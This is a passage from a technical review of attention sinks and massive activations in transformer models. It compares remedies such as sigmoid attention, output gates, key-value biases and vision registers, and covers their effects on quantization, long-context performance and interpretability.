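| Softmax | 60 million | 18.18% | 3.73 | Yes |
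| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | 60 million | 30.24% | 3.74 | Yes |
| Sigmoid | 60 million | 0.44% | 3.70 | No |
| Softmax | 1 billion | 45.11% | 3.07 | Yes |
| Sigmoid | 1 billion | 2.46% | 3.10 | No |

The two sigmoid models with 60 million parameters differ only in the division that makes attention weights sum to one, so this is good evidence that the sum-to-one rule causes both sinks and massive activations in small models. The one-billion-parameter result also matters because a key–value bias failed to prevent massive activations at that size, although in a different training setup.

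The effect on quality is less clear. Sigmoid attention had the lower loss at 60 million parameters, but at one billion its perplexity was 3% higher. Qiu and colleagues note that sigmoid attention can also make training unstable. If every score starts near zero, each of 2,048 tokens gets a weight of about 0.5, and the head outputs about a thousand times the average value instead of the average.

Adding a second softmax may strengthen massive activations. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) studied a one-billion-parameter Llama model modified to use a softmax to weight the contribution of each earlier layer. Both the attention sinks and the outliers became stronger.

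### Forcing the sink

Forced-sink masking is the method by Peng and colleagues that reserves dimensions for the first token. That token is always BOS, and it gets 16 of the 2,048 dimensions. If $m$ is 1 in the reserved dimensions and 0 elsewhere, every layer begins with

$$h_1 \leftarrow m \odot h_1, \qquad h_t \leftarrow (1-m) \odot h_t \quad \text{for } t > 1$$

No other token shares a dimension with BOS, so attention heads can recognize BOS without large values. With 20 billion training tokens, the sink ratio rose from 54% to about 71% at one learning rate and from 33% to about 76% at another. The hidden states still had much smaller norms than in the standard model.

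This result may explain why an ordinary sink token develops massive activations even though the token is the same in every text. These activations may help separate the sink from the tokens that share its dimensions. However, the result doesn't rule out the gradient account, because the mask also blocks gradients in the other 2,032 dimensions.

The accuracy gain from the stronger sink didn't last. After 20 billion tokens, mean accuracy was about two points above the standard model's at all three learning rates. After 100 billion tokens, it was 0.5 points below with 16 reserved dimensions and 0.3 points above with 32. The output gate's two-point lead also disappeared.

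### What is left of the bias explanation?

One of the explanation's two claims is that attention lacks a way to do nothing, so heads use a token for that purpose. The sigmoid experiments support this claim, because sinks and massive activations both disappeared when heads no longer had to distribute a fixed total of attention.

A token seems to need massive activations to act as an attention sink only in certain designs. In the standard design, they are a convenient way to build a sink. When the normalization changes, or BOS has its own dimensions, the model builds the sink in another way.

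If the only goal is smaller activations, sandwich normalization is a smaller change to the model than a gate. In a seven-billion-parameter Llama-style model, it adds about 260,000 parameters, compared with 4.2 million for a gate on each head and 537 million for an elementwise gate. It also leaves the attention formula unchanged, so existing attention code still works. The Gemma models are a reason to still measure the activations during training.

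Sandwich normalization barely changes attention to the first token, so a gate or a key bias is a better choice if the goal is also to stop that token from absorbing attention. A gate may be worth the overhead in deep models trained at high learning rates. In the Qwen team's 48-layer models, both sandwich normalization and the gate kept training stable, but the gate gave a lower perplexity.

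## Do the redesigned models gain at low precision and in long contexts?

Models trained without massive activations lose much less quality when a simple method stores their numbers in 8 or 4 bits. Most of that advantage disappears if the standard model is first rotated after training, which spreads its large values over many dimensions. In what seems to be the only direct comparison, the rotated standard model's perplexity was still 9% to 16% higher than that of the redesigned model, which used a different optimizer and normalization rather than a gate or a bias. In long texts, an output gate made almost no difference up to the trained length, but it helped a lot when researchers extended the model's context to four times that length without further training.

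### One large value and an 8-bit grid

Quantization saves memory and time by using fewer bits for each number. A simple 8-bit method places 127 equally spaced steps on each side of zero and rounds every value to the nearest one:

$$\hat{x} = s \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max |x|}{127}$$

If the largest value is 2,600, the step $s$ is 20.5, and every value smaller than about 10.2 becomes zero, including a typical value of 0.2. In the middle layer of LLaMA2-7B described at the start, only about 100 of the 40,000 activations would stay nonzero. If the largest value were 10, the step would be 0.079 and 0.2 would become 0.24. With 4 bits there are seven steps on each side, so a largest value of 2,600 makes each step 371.

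The damage depends on how many values share a scale. Massive activations occur at only one or two tokens, so giving each token its own scale keeps the grid fine for all the other tokens. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) tested simple 8-bit quantization with a scale per token on several models, and only OPT-6.7B got noticeably worse. Smaller groups help further. *AMXFP4* (2024) found that the kurtosis of activations nearly disappears within groups of 32 values, although the values in a group are then often no longer centered on zero. More scales take more memory and complicate the arithmetic, so using fewer scales is still attractive.

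Massive activations can also exceed the range of a number format. Gemma 3's exceed 65,504, the largest value the 16-bit format float16 can represent. The alternative, bfloat16, has a much wider range but is coarser, with values 16 apart near 2,600.

### The first gates against outliers

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023), the Qualcomm work that Miller's blog post built on, proposed an output gate and a clipped softmax to make models easier to quantize. It studied BERT, an older language model in which every token can attend to the whole text. Over 97% of BERT's outliers occurred at separators, periods and commas, which heads used as sinks when no update was needed.

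A softmax weight can get close to zero but never reach it. Bondarenko and colleagues argue that the gradients therefore keep pushing the scores apart, and the outliers keep growing. Clipped softmax makes exact zeros possible by stretching the weights slightly and cutting off whatever falls below zero:

$$a_j \leftarrow \text{clip}\left((1-\gamma)\,a_j + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\right), \qquad \gamma < 0$$

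With $\gamma = -0.03$, every attention weight below 0.029 becomes zero. A BERT head can then output zero by spreading its attention evenly over 128 tokens, because each token gets a weight of 0.008.

The table shows perplexity for BERT and OPT (a family of GPT-style models) and ImageNet accuracy for a small vision transformer. The 8-bit versions use one scale for each whole set of activations.

| Model | Change | Full precision | 8-bit | Largest activation |
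| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, 109M | None | 4.49 | 1,294 | 735 |
| | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 4.52 | 21.5 |
| | Gate | 4.45 | 4.65 | 39.2 |
| OPT, 125M | None | 15.84 | 21.18 | 340 |
| | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 37.20 | 63.2 |
| | Gate | 15.55 | 16.02 | 8.7 |
| OPT, 350M | None | 13.19 | 37.52 | 253 |
| | Gate | 13.01 | 14.42 | 65.4 |
| OPT, 1.3B | None | 12.13 | 989.6 | 428 |
| | Gate | 12.21 | 29.95 | 67.2 |
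| Vision, 22M | None | 80.75% | 69.24% | 359 |
| | Clipped softmax | 80.89% | 79.77% | 73.7 |
| | Gate | 81.01% | 79.82% | 79.8 |

The gate preserved full-precision performance in every model, but it protected the larger OPT models less well against quantization. Quantization raised the gated model's perplexity by 3% at 125 million parameters, 11% at 350 million and 145% at 1.3 billion. At 8 bits, the largest gated model is far better than the standard one, but both perform too poorly to be useful.

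Clipped softmax failed in OPT, and Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation. The largest activation fell from 340 to 63, but average kurtosis rose from 1,778 to 19,728, so the remaining outliers stood out even more from the ordinary values. The method may have failed because an OPT token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A fixed threshold that removes evenly spread attention at position 500 does nothing at position 3, where each of the three available tokens gets a third of the weight. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (Liao and Monz, 2024) presents an improved version that works for models of this kind.

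### Training in 8 bits

Quantizing a finished model is easier than training one at low precision, because an overflow during training can ruin the whole run. A common 8-bit floating-point format (FP8) only reaches 448. Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, dealt with this by adding a penalty on large activations to the training loss. The penalty is the average of

$$\left(\frac{|x|}{3}\right)^4$$

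over every value in the hidden states, multiplied by 0.01. A value of 0.2 contributes about 0.00002 to the average's sum, while a value of 2,600 contributes about 560 billion. The method needs no change to the architecture.

They also tested two of the explicit remedies in a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. An and colleagues tested the same scaling factor.

| Change | Perplexity, 16-bit training | Perplexity, 8-bit training | Largest activation in training |
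| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.04 | 169.81 | 823 |
| Key–value bias | 19.79 | 24.93 | 163 |
| Scaling factor | 19.34 | 23.81 | 135 |
| TWEO | 18.68 | 19.26 | 17 |

The key–value bias prevented the collapse, but 8-bit training still raised the model's perplexity by 26%, compared with 3% for TWEO. So reducing massive activations to somewhat above 100 was not enough to prevent a large increase in perplexity in this setup.

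The setup was deliberately harsh, with one scale per tensor and nearly everything in 8 bits. DeepSeek-V3's developers trained it largely in FP8 by giving small blocks of values their own scales and keeping sensitive parts at higher precision. So 8-bit training is possible with massive activations, but it is more complicated. Liang and colleagues report that their simpler approach processed 36% more tokens per second than 16-bit training.

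TWEO also worked at seven billion parameters, where 8-bit training reached a perplexity of 12.02. There was no 16-bit run at that size for comparison, and two of the smaller 16-bit standard models collapsed, so their scores come from the best checkpoint before the collapse. Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The failed seven-billion-parameter run has a perplexity of 67.12 in the table and 183.1 in the text. Both values indicate failure, but the exact size of the gap between that run and TWEO's isn't reliable.

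The same group compared three attention changes and TWEO in Swin-T, a small image model with 28 million parameters. The largest activation after training was 534 in the standard model, 143 with Miller's extra 1, 135 with a key–value bias, 126 with an output gate and 15 with TWEO. Accuracy was 81.2% for the standard model and 80.7% with the gate, and the others were between these two or slightly above 81.2%. None of the three attention changes clearly beat the others in this test.

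For quantization after training, much of TWEO's advantage comes from one choice about what to quantize. Many methods quantize the inputs to each linear layer but leave the hidden state itself at 16 bits. SmoothQuant, which shifts some of the range of the activations into the weights, is one of them. These are 8-bit results for GPT-2 XL:

| Model and method | Hidden state | One scale per tensor | One scale per token |
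| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, simple rounding | 8-bit | 1,799 | 23.35 |
| Standard, SmoothQuant | 8-bit | 1,877 | 21.93 |
| Standard, SmoothQuant | 16-bit | 14.81 | 14.01 |
| TWEO, simple rounding | 8-bit | 13.06 | 12.63 |

Before quantization, the standard model had a perplexity of 13.84 and the TWEO model 12.39. SmoothQuant with a 16-bit hidden state raises the standard model's perplexity by only 1% to 7%, about as much as simple rounding raises the TWEO model's. TWEO's advantage is that the hidden state can be stored in 8 bits too.

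### Rotating the outliers away

The main objection to redesigning a model for the sake of quantization is that there are good ways to deal with outliers after training. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, multiply the hidden state $h$ by a rotation matrix $Q$ and fold the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights:

$$(hQ)(Q^\top W) = hW$$

Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so RMSNorm still divides by the same number once its learned scales have been moved into the weights. The model computes exactly the same function, but its large values are spread out. In a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, the rotation turns a single value of 2,600 into 4,096 values of about 41. Only a few of these rotations add computation when the model runs.

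For LLaMA2-7B, which has massive activations of about that size, the results at 8 bits leave almost nothing to improve.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit, simple rounding | 4-bit, simple rounding | 4-bit, GPTQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 5.50 | 8.37 | 6.10 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 3.32 | 3.33 | 4.14 | 3.79 |

(GPTQ is a method that chooses how to round the weights so that their errors partly cancel. All the quantized versions are rotated.)

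At 4 bits, LLaMA2-7B's mean accuracy on six tasks still fell from 69.8% to 65.6%, and LLaMA2-70B's from 77.1% to 76.0%. One reason may be that the 4-bit quantization step is nearly 6 for a token whose rotated values are all near 41 or −41, so rounding still erases everything else in its hidden state.

Later methods try to reduce the quantization error that remains after rotation. *SmoothRot* (2025) found outliers above 1,000 at the input to the last matrix of the feed-forward block. Rescaling the dimensions there before rotating closed about 10% to 30% of the remaining gap to the unquantized model. *OffQ* (2026) uses a rotation that turns an outlier into a shared offset for a group of values. If every value in a group is near 41, the quantizer can subtract 41 and use its steps for the differences. SpinQuant learns the rotation instead of choosing it at random. *KurTail* (Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski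 and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes at least four H100 GPUs for Llama3-70B, while its own method needs only one and so takes far less compute than training a new model.

### Is there still a gain after rotation?

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, provide the direct comparison. They trained two Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. One used Adam and the standard design. The other combined three changes:

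- the Muon optimizer, which gives the update to each weight matrix roughly the same size in every direction, instead of rescaling each parameter separately
- an RMSNorm with a single learned scale for the whole hidden state
- an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings, which spreads out any large values that start there and can be merged into the embeddings after training.

Muon ran at 97.9% of Adam's speed. The model trained with Muon had an excess kurtosis of 0.04 (a bell curve has 0), compared with 1,818 for an Adam model in a shorter run. It had no massive activations, but it still had attention sinks, like the models with changed normalization.

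Here are both models' WikiText perplexities at 4 bits after different treatments:

| Treatment after training | Standard model | Redesigned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple rounding | 14,476 | 45.9 |
| Rotation inside feed-forward blocks only | 4,794 | 19.3 |
| GPTQ | 3,723 | 14.3 |
| QuaRot | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| SpinQuant | 14.9 | 13.7 |

The standard model is unusable at 4 bits without a full rotation, but with one its perplexity is only 16% higher than the redesigned model's under QuaRot and 9% higher under SpinQuant. Part of that gap may be unrelated to outliers, since in runs of 100 billion tokens the redesigned model already had about 2% lower perplexity before quantization (11.2 against 11.4).

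Redesign and rotation also work together, since the redesigned model did best with SpinQuant. With GPTQ and no full rotation, it reached 14.3, slightly better than the standard model with SpinQuant. A redesign can therefore replace full rotation, but the gain in quality is modest.

In the shorter runs, the redesign's advantage was larger when activations had fewer bits. With simple rounding to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, mean accuracy over ten benchmarks was 39.7% for the standard design and 40.6% for the redesign. With 4-bit activations, the figures were 26.8% and 37.5%.

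There seems to be no published test of how well an output gate or a key–value bias compares with rotation. Kaul and colleagues compared their combination of an extra 1 and OrthoAdam only with basic quantization of a standard model.

Attention isn't the only source of outliers. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked large values while training models in a 4-bit format. They found outliers in the feed-forward blocks of standard models and in models with linear attention, which has no softmax. In the linear-attention models, the inputs to the gates that control how quickly stored information decays ranged from about −120 to 80. These are not output gates, but any gate can need extreme inputs if its value has to be almost exactly 0 or 1. They reduced the loss gap to 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58% by using higher precision for the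 most sensitive operations and correcting the rounding errors in the worst dimensions. This suggests that 4-bit training can come close to 16-bit training without eliminating outliers.

### Stretching a model to longer texts

The benefit of an output gate is easier to see in long texts. Qiu and colleagues took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, with and without the gate, and trained them on another 80 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000 tokens. They then extended the context of both to 128,000 tokens without further training, using YaRN, a method that rescales the angles by which a model rotates its queries and keys to represent position.

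The table shows scores on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks such as finding several planted facts in a long text.

| Text length | Before YaRN: standard | Before YaRN: gated | After YaRN: standard | After YaRN: gated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 8,000 | 85.9 | 87.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 61.2 | 76.7 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
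| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scores 58.8 and the standard model 31.7. Before YaRN, the two models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, so the standard model's attention sink wasn't stopping it from using a long text. After YaRN, the standard model's score at that length fell by 41.6 points and the gated model's by 6.9. Most of the gap at 128,000 tokens comes from how poorly the standard model handles YaRN's change to the rotary angles.

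Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because the standard model uses its sink to adjust how attention is distributed, and the sink can't adapt to new angles without training. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that sinks depend on a small angle between the queries and the first token's key. A gate doesn't depend on that angle. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is still a hypothesis, and they say they have no rigorous one.

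A fairer practical test would train both models briefly after applying YaRN, or train them on 128,000-token texts from the start. The standard model might then recover much of what it lost. The same test would also be useful for a model with a key–value bias. The bias's key doesn't belong to any position, so if the explanation is right, a model that leaves that key unrotated should tolerate YaRN well too.

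### The million-token study

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (September 2026) tested texts of at most 768 tokens in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, despite its title. Their models had about one million parameters and were trained on texts of 96 tokens. They also review Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and an advertised context of a million tokens, but they didn't measure its sinks or activations.

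At 96 tokens, the standard model gave 31.6% of its attention to the first token and the gated model 26.1%. This difference is well within the variation between runs, since three runs of the standard model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates were mostly open, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' large model. The small models trained for only 1,500 steps, which may have been too few for the gates to close.

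The largest activation fell from 75 to 36, but neither value is massive. We can learn little from the models' ability to find a planted fact, because they scored close to chance. They answered correctly 32% of the time without the gate and 28% with it, and returning one of the planted values at random would give 25%.

The clearest result came from training rather than the gate, with first-token attention falling to 4.9% when the loss counted only the final answer instead of every position. Results were similar in all three runs. This fits the idea that sinks form because heads have to produce an output at many positions where they have no useful information to add.

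Rizwan and colleagues have published a plan for measuring Kimi K3 itself at seven context lengths from 4,000 to one million tokens. Their success criteria, set in advance, include first-token attention below 5% at every length. Until someone carries out the plan, the longest context in any published comparison of a gated and an ungated model is still 128,000 tokens.

### Gates in released models

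The Qwen team ran the main experiments on output gates and used them in Qwen3-Next. Moonshot AI also uses them in Kimi K3. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 24 of that model's 93 layers use softmax attention with an output gate, and the other 69 use linear attention. OpenAI instead chose a sink logit for gpt-oss.

These choices show that the designs can be trained at very large scale, and that several developers found them worth the small overhead. But Kimi K3 also replaced the usual sum of layer outputs with attention over earlier layers, and dropped explicit position information. It also uses linear-attention layers, whereas its predecessor used softmax attention in every layer. With so many changes at once, a better benchmark score doesn't show that the gate helped. Kimi K3 can handle a million tokens efficiently mainly because the memory use of its linear-attention layers doesn't grow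 with the length of the text.

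## Would models without massive activations be easier to explain?

Models without massive activations would probably be somewhat easier to explain, but no one seems to have measured this in a language model. The best evidence comes from vision transformers. Adding extra tokens to hold the outliers raised scores on an object-finding test by 14 to 20 points in two of three models and lowered them in the third. In language models, massive activations distort the results of several analysis tools, but researchers can correct for much of this after training, so redesigning a model may help little.

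### A named part instead of a hidden one

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argued that people should build models they can understand directly. An explanation made afterwards is a second, simpler model, and it is wrong wherever it disagrees with the original.

Rudin was mainly concerned with models that people can read in full, such as short lists of rules for predicting whether someone will commit another crime. A transformer with a key–value bias can't be read that way, but a weaker version of the argument still applies. If a model will need a certain function, its designers can include a separate part for it, so that researchers don't have to discover later that the model implements it using the first token and a feed-forward block.

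That discovery took years with GPT-2. OpenAI released the model in 2019, researchers noticed its extreme feature dimensions by 2021, and they still disagree about what massive activations are for.

Mingjie Sun et al. suggested that their key–value bias could make attention maps more interpretable, but didn't test this. In their survey, Su and colleagues list interpretability as an advantage of learnable biases, but note that the field has no standard way to compare them.

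Each of the explicit parts would let a researcher read something directly:

| Part | What it shows | What it leaves unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key–value bias | The constant $v'$ that the head can add, and how much weight it gets at each token | Why a token's query matches $k'$ |
| Key bias | How much of its attention the head discards at each token | Why a token's query matches $k'$ |
| Sink logit | How high the text's scores must be to get most of the attention | Why the text scores as it does |
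| Output gate | How much of the head's output passes at each token | Why the gate opens |

For example, Guo and colleagues found a head in LLaMA2-7B that is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia text. In a model with a key bias, researchers could find such heads by comparing each head's average attention weight on the bias across kinds of text, without first identifying which token serves as the sink.

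However, a part's name only describes what it can do. The model may not use it, or may use it for only some of the job. In Owen and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model, the key–value bias attracted most of the attention in only a few layers, and the BOS token took over after that. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has massive activations even though it has sink logits.

### What massive activations do to analysis tools

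Researchers often compare hidden states by cosine similarity, which is a sum with one term per feature dimension:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_k \frac{u_k v_k}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

If a few dimensions have very large values, their terms determine the result. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each dimension contributed over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens. The transformers in the table have 768 dimensions. Word2Vec is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

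| Model and layer | Average similarity | Share from the top dimension | Share from the top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |

Removing the dimension that contributed most to cosine similarity in BERT's layer 11 almost completely changed which tokens looked similar. The new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated the similarities had very little effect on the models' predictions, so cosine similarity there mostly measures something the models hardly use.

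These dimensions responded especially strongly to periods and to the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens in the first position had an average similarity above 0.99 to each other, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere.

Only part of this problem comes from massive activations, though. XLNet's top dimension had an average value of 180 across tokens, which makes it more like an outlier feature than a massive activation. A key–value bias or an extra 1 in the softmax wouldn't necessarily remove it. In Kaul and colleagues' models, the extra 1 left large values at tokens throughout the text.

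Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. They approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, chosen from many thousands, and researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a concept. Training minimizes the squared difference between the hidden state and the sum, so large values count far more than small ones.

In the earlier example with values of 2,600 and 1,500, the first token's hidden state has a squared length of about 9,010,000. An ordinary token with 0.2 in all 4,096 dimensions has a squared length of about 164, so the first token's is about 55,000 times as large. A 1% error in the largest value adds 676 to the loss, about four times as much as ignoring an ordinary token completely would add.

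Researchers therefore commonly leave the first token out when they train sparse autoencoders. This is easy, but they then can't use the autoencoder to explain the token that many heads attend to most. Periods and newlines with massive activations also need separate treatment.

Attention maps are harder to read when the first token receives most of a head's attention. If it receives 80%, the other tokens share 20%, and the differences between them are barely visible in a plot.

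### Registers in vision transformers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied image patches with unusually large hidden states. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patches had a norm above 150, while most had a norm below 100. These outliers were mostly patches that closely resembled their neighbors.

The outlier patches had lost much of their own content. A linear model could identify a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. But the outliers represented the image as a whole much better. A linear classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photo 79.1% of the time from a single outlier patch, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary patch.

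Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They added four register tokens to hold that information and trained three kinds of model with and without them. DeiT-III learns from labeled images, OpenCLIP from images with captions, and DINOv2 from images alone.

| Model | ImageNet | ADE20k | Objects, VOC 2007 | Objects, VOC 2012 | Objects, COCO |
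| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 | 38.9 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 10.7 |
| With registers | 84.7 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 32.7 | 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 26.6 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 31.0 |
| With registers | 78.1 | 26.7 | 37.1 | 42.0 | 27.9 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 26.9 |
| With registers | 84.8 | 47.9 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 42.0 |

The registers removed the outliers from the image patches in all three models, and accuracy on ImageNet and ADE20k stayed the same or rose slightly. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation.

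The last three columns are more relevant to explanation. They show how often a method called LOST finds an object in an image without using labels. LOST compares the patches' keys or values, starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, and adds patches similar to it. The score therefore measures how much a simple procedure can extract from the model's internal vectors.

OpenCLIP's scores fell slightly with registers. LOST uses that model's values, which showed no artifacts even without registers. Removing outliers does little for an analysis tool if they don't affect the vectors it uses. Vectors can also be readable without registers. The original DINO model had no such artifacts and scored 61.9 on VOC 2007, higher than DINOv2 with registers.

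Some designs now include registers by default. *ViT-5* (2026) uses four and attributes its clearer attention maps to the registers together with a change in how the model represents position, so the registers' own contribution is unclear.

### Moving the outliers after training

Darcet and colleagues had to train new models, but Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) got much of the same benefit from existing ones in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. They found that a few neurons in the feed-forward blocks create the outliers, and used 10 of these neurons in one OpenCLIP model and 45 in DINOv2. They added an extra token, copied each neuron's highest activation to it, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. This moved the outliers from the image tokens to the extra token.

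The table shows two measures of how readable the models became. For the second, Jiang and colleagues turned the last layer's attention map directly into an outline of the object and measured its overlap with the correct outline.

| Model | Objects, VOC 2007 | Overlap with the object | Pixels labeled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 32.2 | 38.3 | 87.6 |
| Trained registers | 56.2 | 33.9 | 91.4 |
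| Register added afterwards | 53.8 | 38.9 | 87.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 30.8 | 34.7 | 76.0 |
| Register added afterwards | 30.9 | 40.0 | 74.2 |

The attention maps improved less clearly than the object-finding scores. DINOv2 with trained registers had lower overlap than the standard model but labeled more pixels correctly. A cleaner-looking map is not necessarily a more accurate guide to where the object is.

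Jiang and colleagues also added a register to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Its average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. Without the register, some of the language model's attention went to outlier patches irrelevant to the question. With it, the attention map for a question about the nearest man in a photo showed that the model was attending to the wrong place. An explanation should reveal this kind of error, but a few selected examples can't show how often these maps would do so.

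Finding the neurons also gave the researchers some control over the model. Words printed in an image can mislead CLIP about what the image shows. Moving the outliers onto the patches with the words reduced the success rate of attacks that exploit this weakness from 50.5% to 7.5%.

In a further experiment, they replaced the outliers with a key–value bias. They averaged the extra token's key and value in each head of an OpenCLIP model over 1,000 images, used the averages as $k'$ and $v'$, and set the neurons responsible for the outliers to zero. Zeroing the neurons alone reduced ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Adding the biases restored it to 71.3%, and no outliers appeared in any layer.

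This shows directly that an explicit bias can do the same job as the outliers in a trained model. It also contradicts the survey by Su and colleagues, which lists as a limitation that such biases can't be added to a model without retraining. But the experiment covered one vision model, whose massive activations are much smaller than those of most language models. Jiang and colleagues left language models to future work.

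### Is a register really a constant?

Registers behave like constants in image classification. Fixing DINOv2's registers to their averages hardly changed its accuracy. Mingjie Sun et al. repeated the test on three masked autoencoders (vision models trained to fill in missing patches), and accuracy didn't change at all.

But registers also contain information about the image. In Darcet and colleagues' aircraft test, a linear classifier reached 71.1% accuracy using one register. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained models to reconstruct images from the output of DINOv2. Reconstructions were more accurate when these models received the registers as well as the patches. Swapping in registers from a recolored version of the image, with the patches kept fixed, moved the reconstruction's colors towards that version.

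These findings are compatible, because a token can carry information that a classifier doesn't need. But they show that whether a register acts as a bias depends on the model and task, so researchers have to check. A key–value bias needs no such check, because its $k'$ and $v'$ are the same for every input and so can't carry information about the image.

This makes the key–value bias easier to explain than registers, though it is not always more effective. In the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 experiments, only registers eliminated the outlier patches.

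### Attention weights as explanations

Cleaner attention maps are useful only if attention weights explain something. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) questioned whether they do in recurrent networks with an attention layer. The weights correlated only weakly with other measures of which words mattered, and the researchers could often find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction.

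Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each example, which doesn't show that a trained model would produce such weights. They proposed stricter tests and argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what people want from one.

Attention sinks clearly show that attention weights can be a poor measure of how much a token contributes to a head's output. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 10% on another token, whose value vector has length 1. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the output, and the other contributes one of length 0.10. The first token therefore gets nine times as much attention but contributes slightly less.

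A key bias fixes this error because its value is known in advance to be exactly zero. It doesn't help with differences in length between the other tokens' values, or with the information from other tokens that each token's hidden state already contains by the middle layers.

An explicit bias can still absorb most of the attention, as it did in Mingjie Sun et al.'s GPT-2, leaving the attention map no less lopsided than before. But a researcher can leave out the bias and rescale the other weights. If the bias gets 87% of the weight, dividing the other weights by 0.13 gives the head's attention within the text, and the 87% separately shows how little the head drew on the text.

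The same calculation works in a standard model once someone has identified the sink. But the first token in a standard model is also a word, so a head might attend to it for its meaning. An explicit bias or gate makes this ambiguity less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some heads in gpt-oss-20b still attend to the first token, and it isn't clear whether they use it for its meaning or as a constant.

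### The gate gets in the way of linear analysis

An output gate could make one kind of analysis harder. In a standard head, token $j$ contributes

$$a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

to token $i$, where $x_j$ is the normalized hidden state of token $j$, $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the values, and $W_O$ is the head's part of the combining layer. The product $W_O W_V$ is one fixed matrix. A researcher can study it without running the model and learn what the head would copy from any token it attends to.

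With an elementwise gate $g_i$, the contribution becomes

$$a_{ij}\, W_O\, \text{diag}(g_i)\, W_V x_j$$

where $\text{diag}(g_i)$ multiplies each number in the value by its own factor. The matrix between the two tokens now depends on token $i$, so the head can copy different information at different points in the text. A researcher can record the gate's values for one text and treat them as fixed, as researchers already do with attention weights. The explanation then holds only for that text.

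A headwise gate avoids most of this problem. Its $g_i$ is a single number, so it scales the head's output without changing the matrix $W_O W_V$. In Qiu and colleagues' models, the headwise gate also came close to the elementwise gate in perplexity and removed massive activations almost as well. It seems clearly preferable for anyone who wants an explainable model.

### Why not just subtract the constant?

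A researcher who understands massive activations can often work around them. Timkey and van Schijndel standardized each dimension, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, before computing cosine similarity. The similarities then agreed better with human judgments of word similarity in almost every layer. Jiang and colleagues' conversion goes further by turning the hidden constant into an explicit one without training.

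These workarounds have limits. Subtracting the mean wasn't enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the problematic dimensions also varied a lot. The right correction also differs between models, since massive activations may occur only at the first token, at periods too, or only when the text begins with a BOS token. Researchers therefore have to locate them again in each new model.

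Massive activations also make the neurons that create them harder to explain. Researchers often label a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what those inputs share. The neurons that Jiang and colleagues found don't respond to any particular image content, so this procedure would give them a misleading label or none. In language models, the feed-forward block that creates massive activations also processes every ordinary token, so an explanation of its weights has to cover both functions. In a model that never formed massive activations, it would only have to cover the processing of ordinary tokens.

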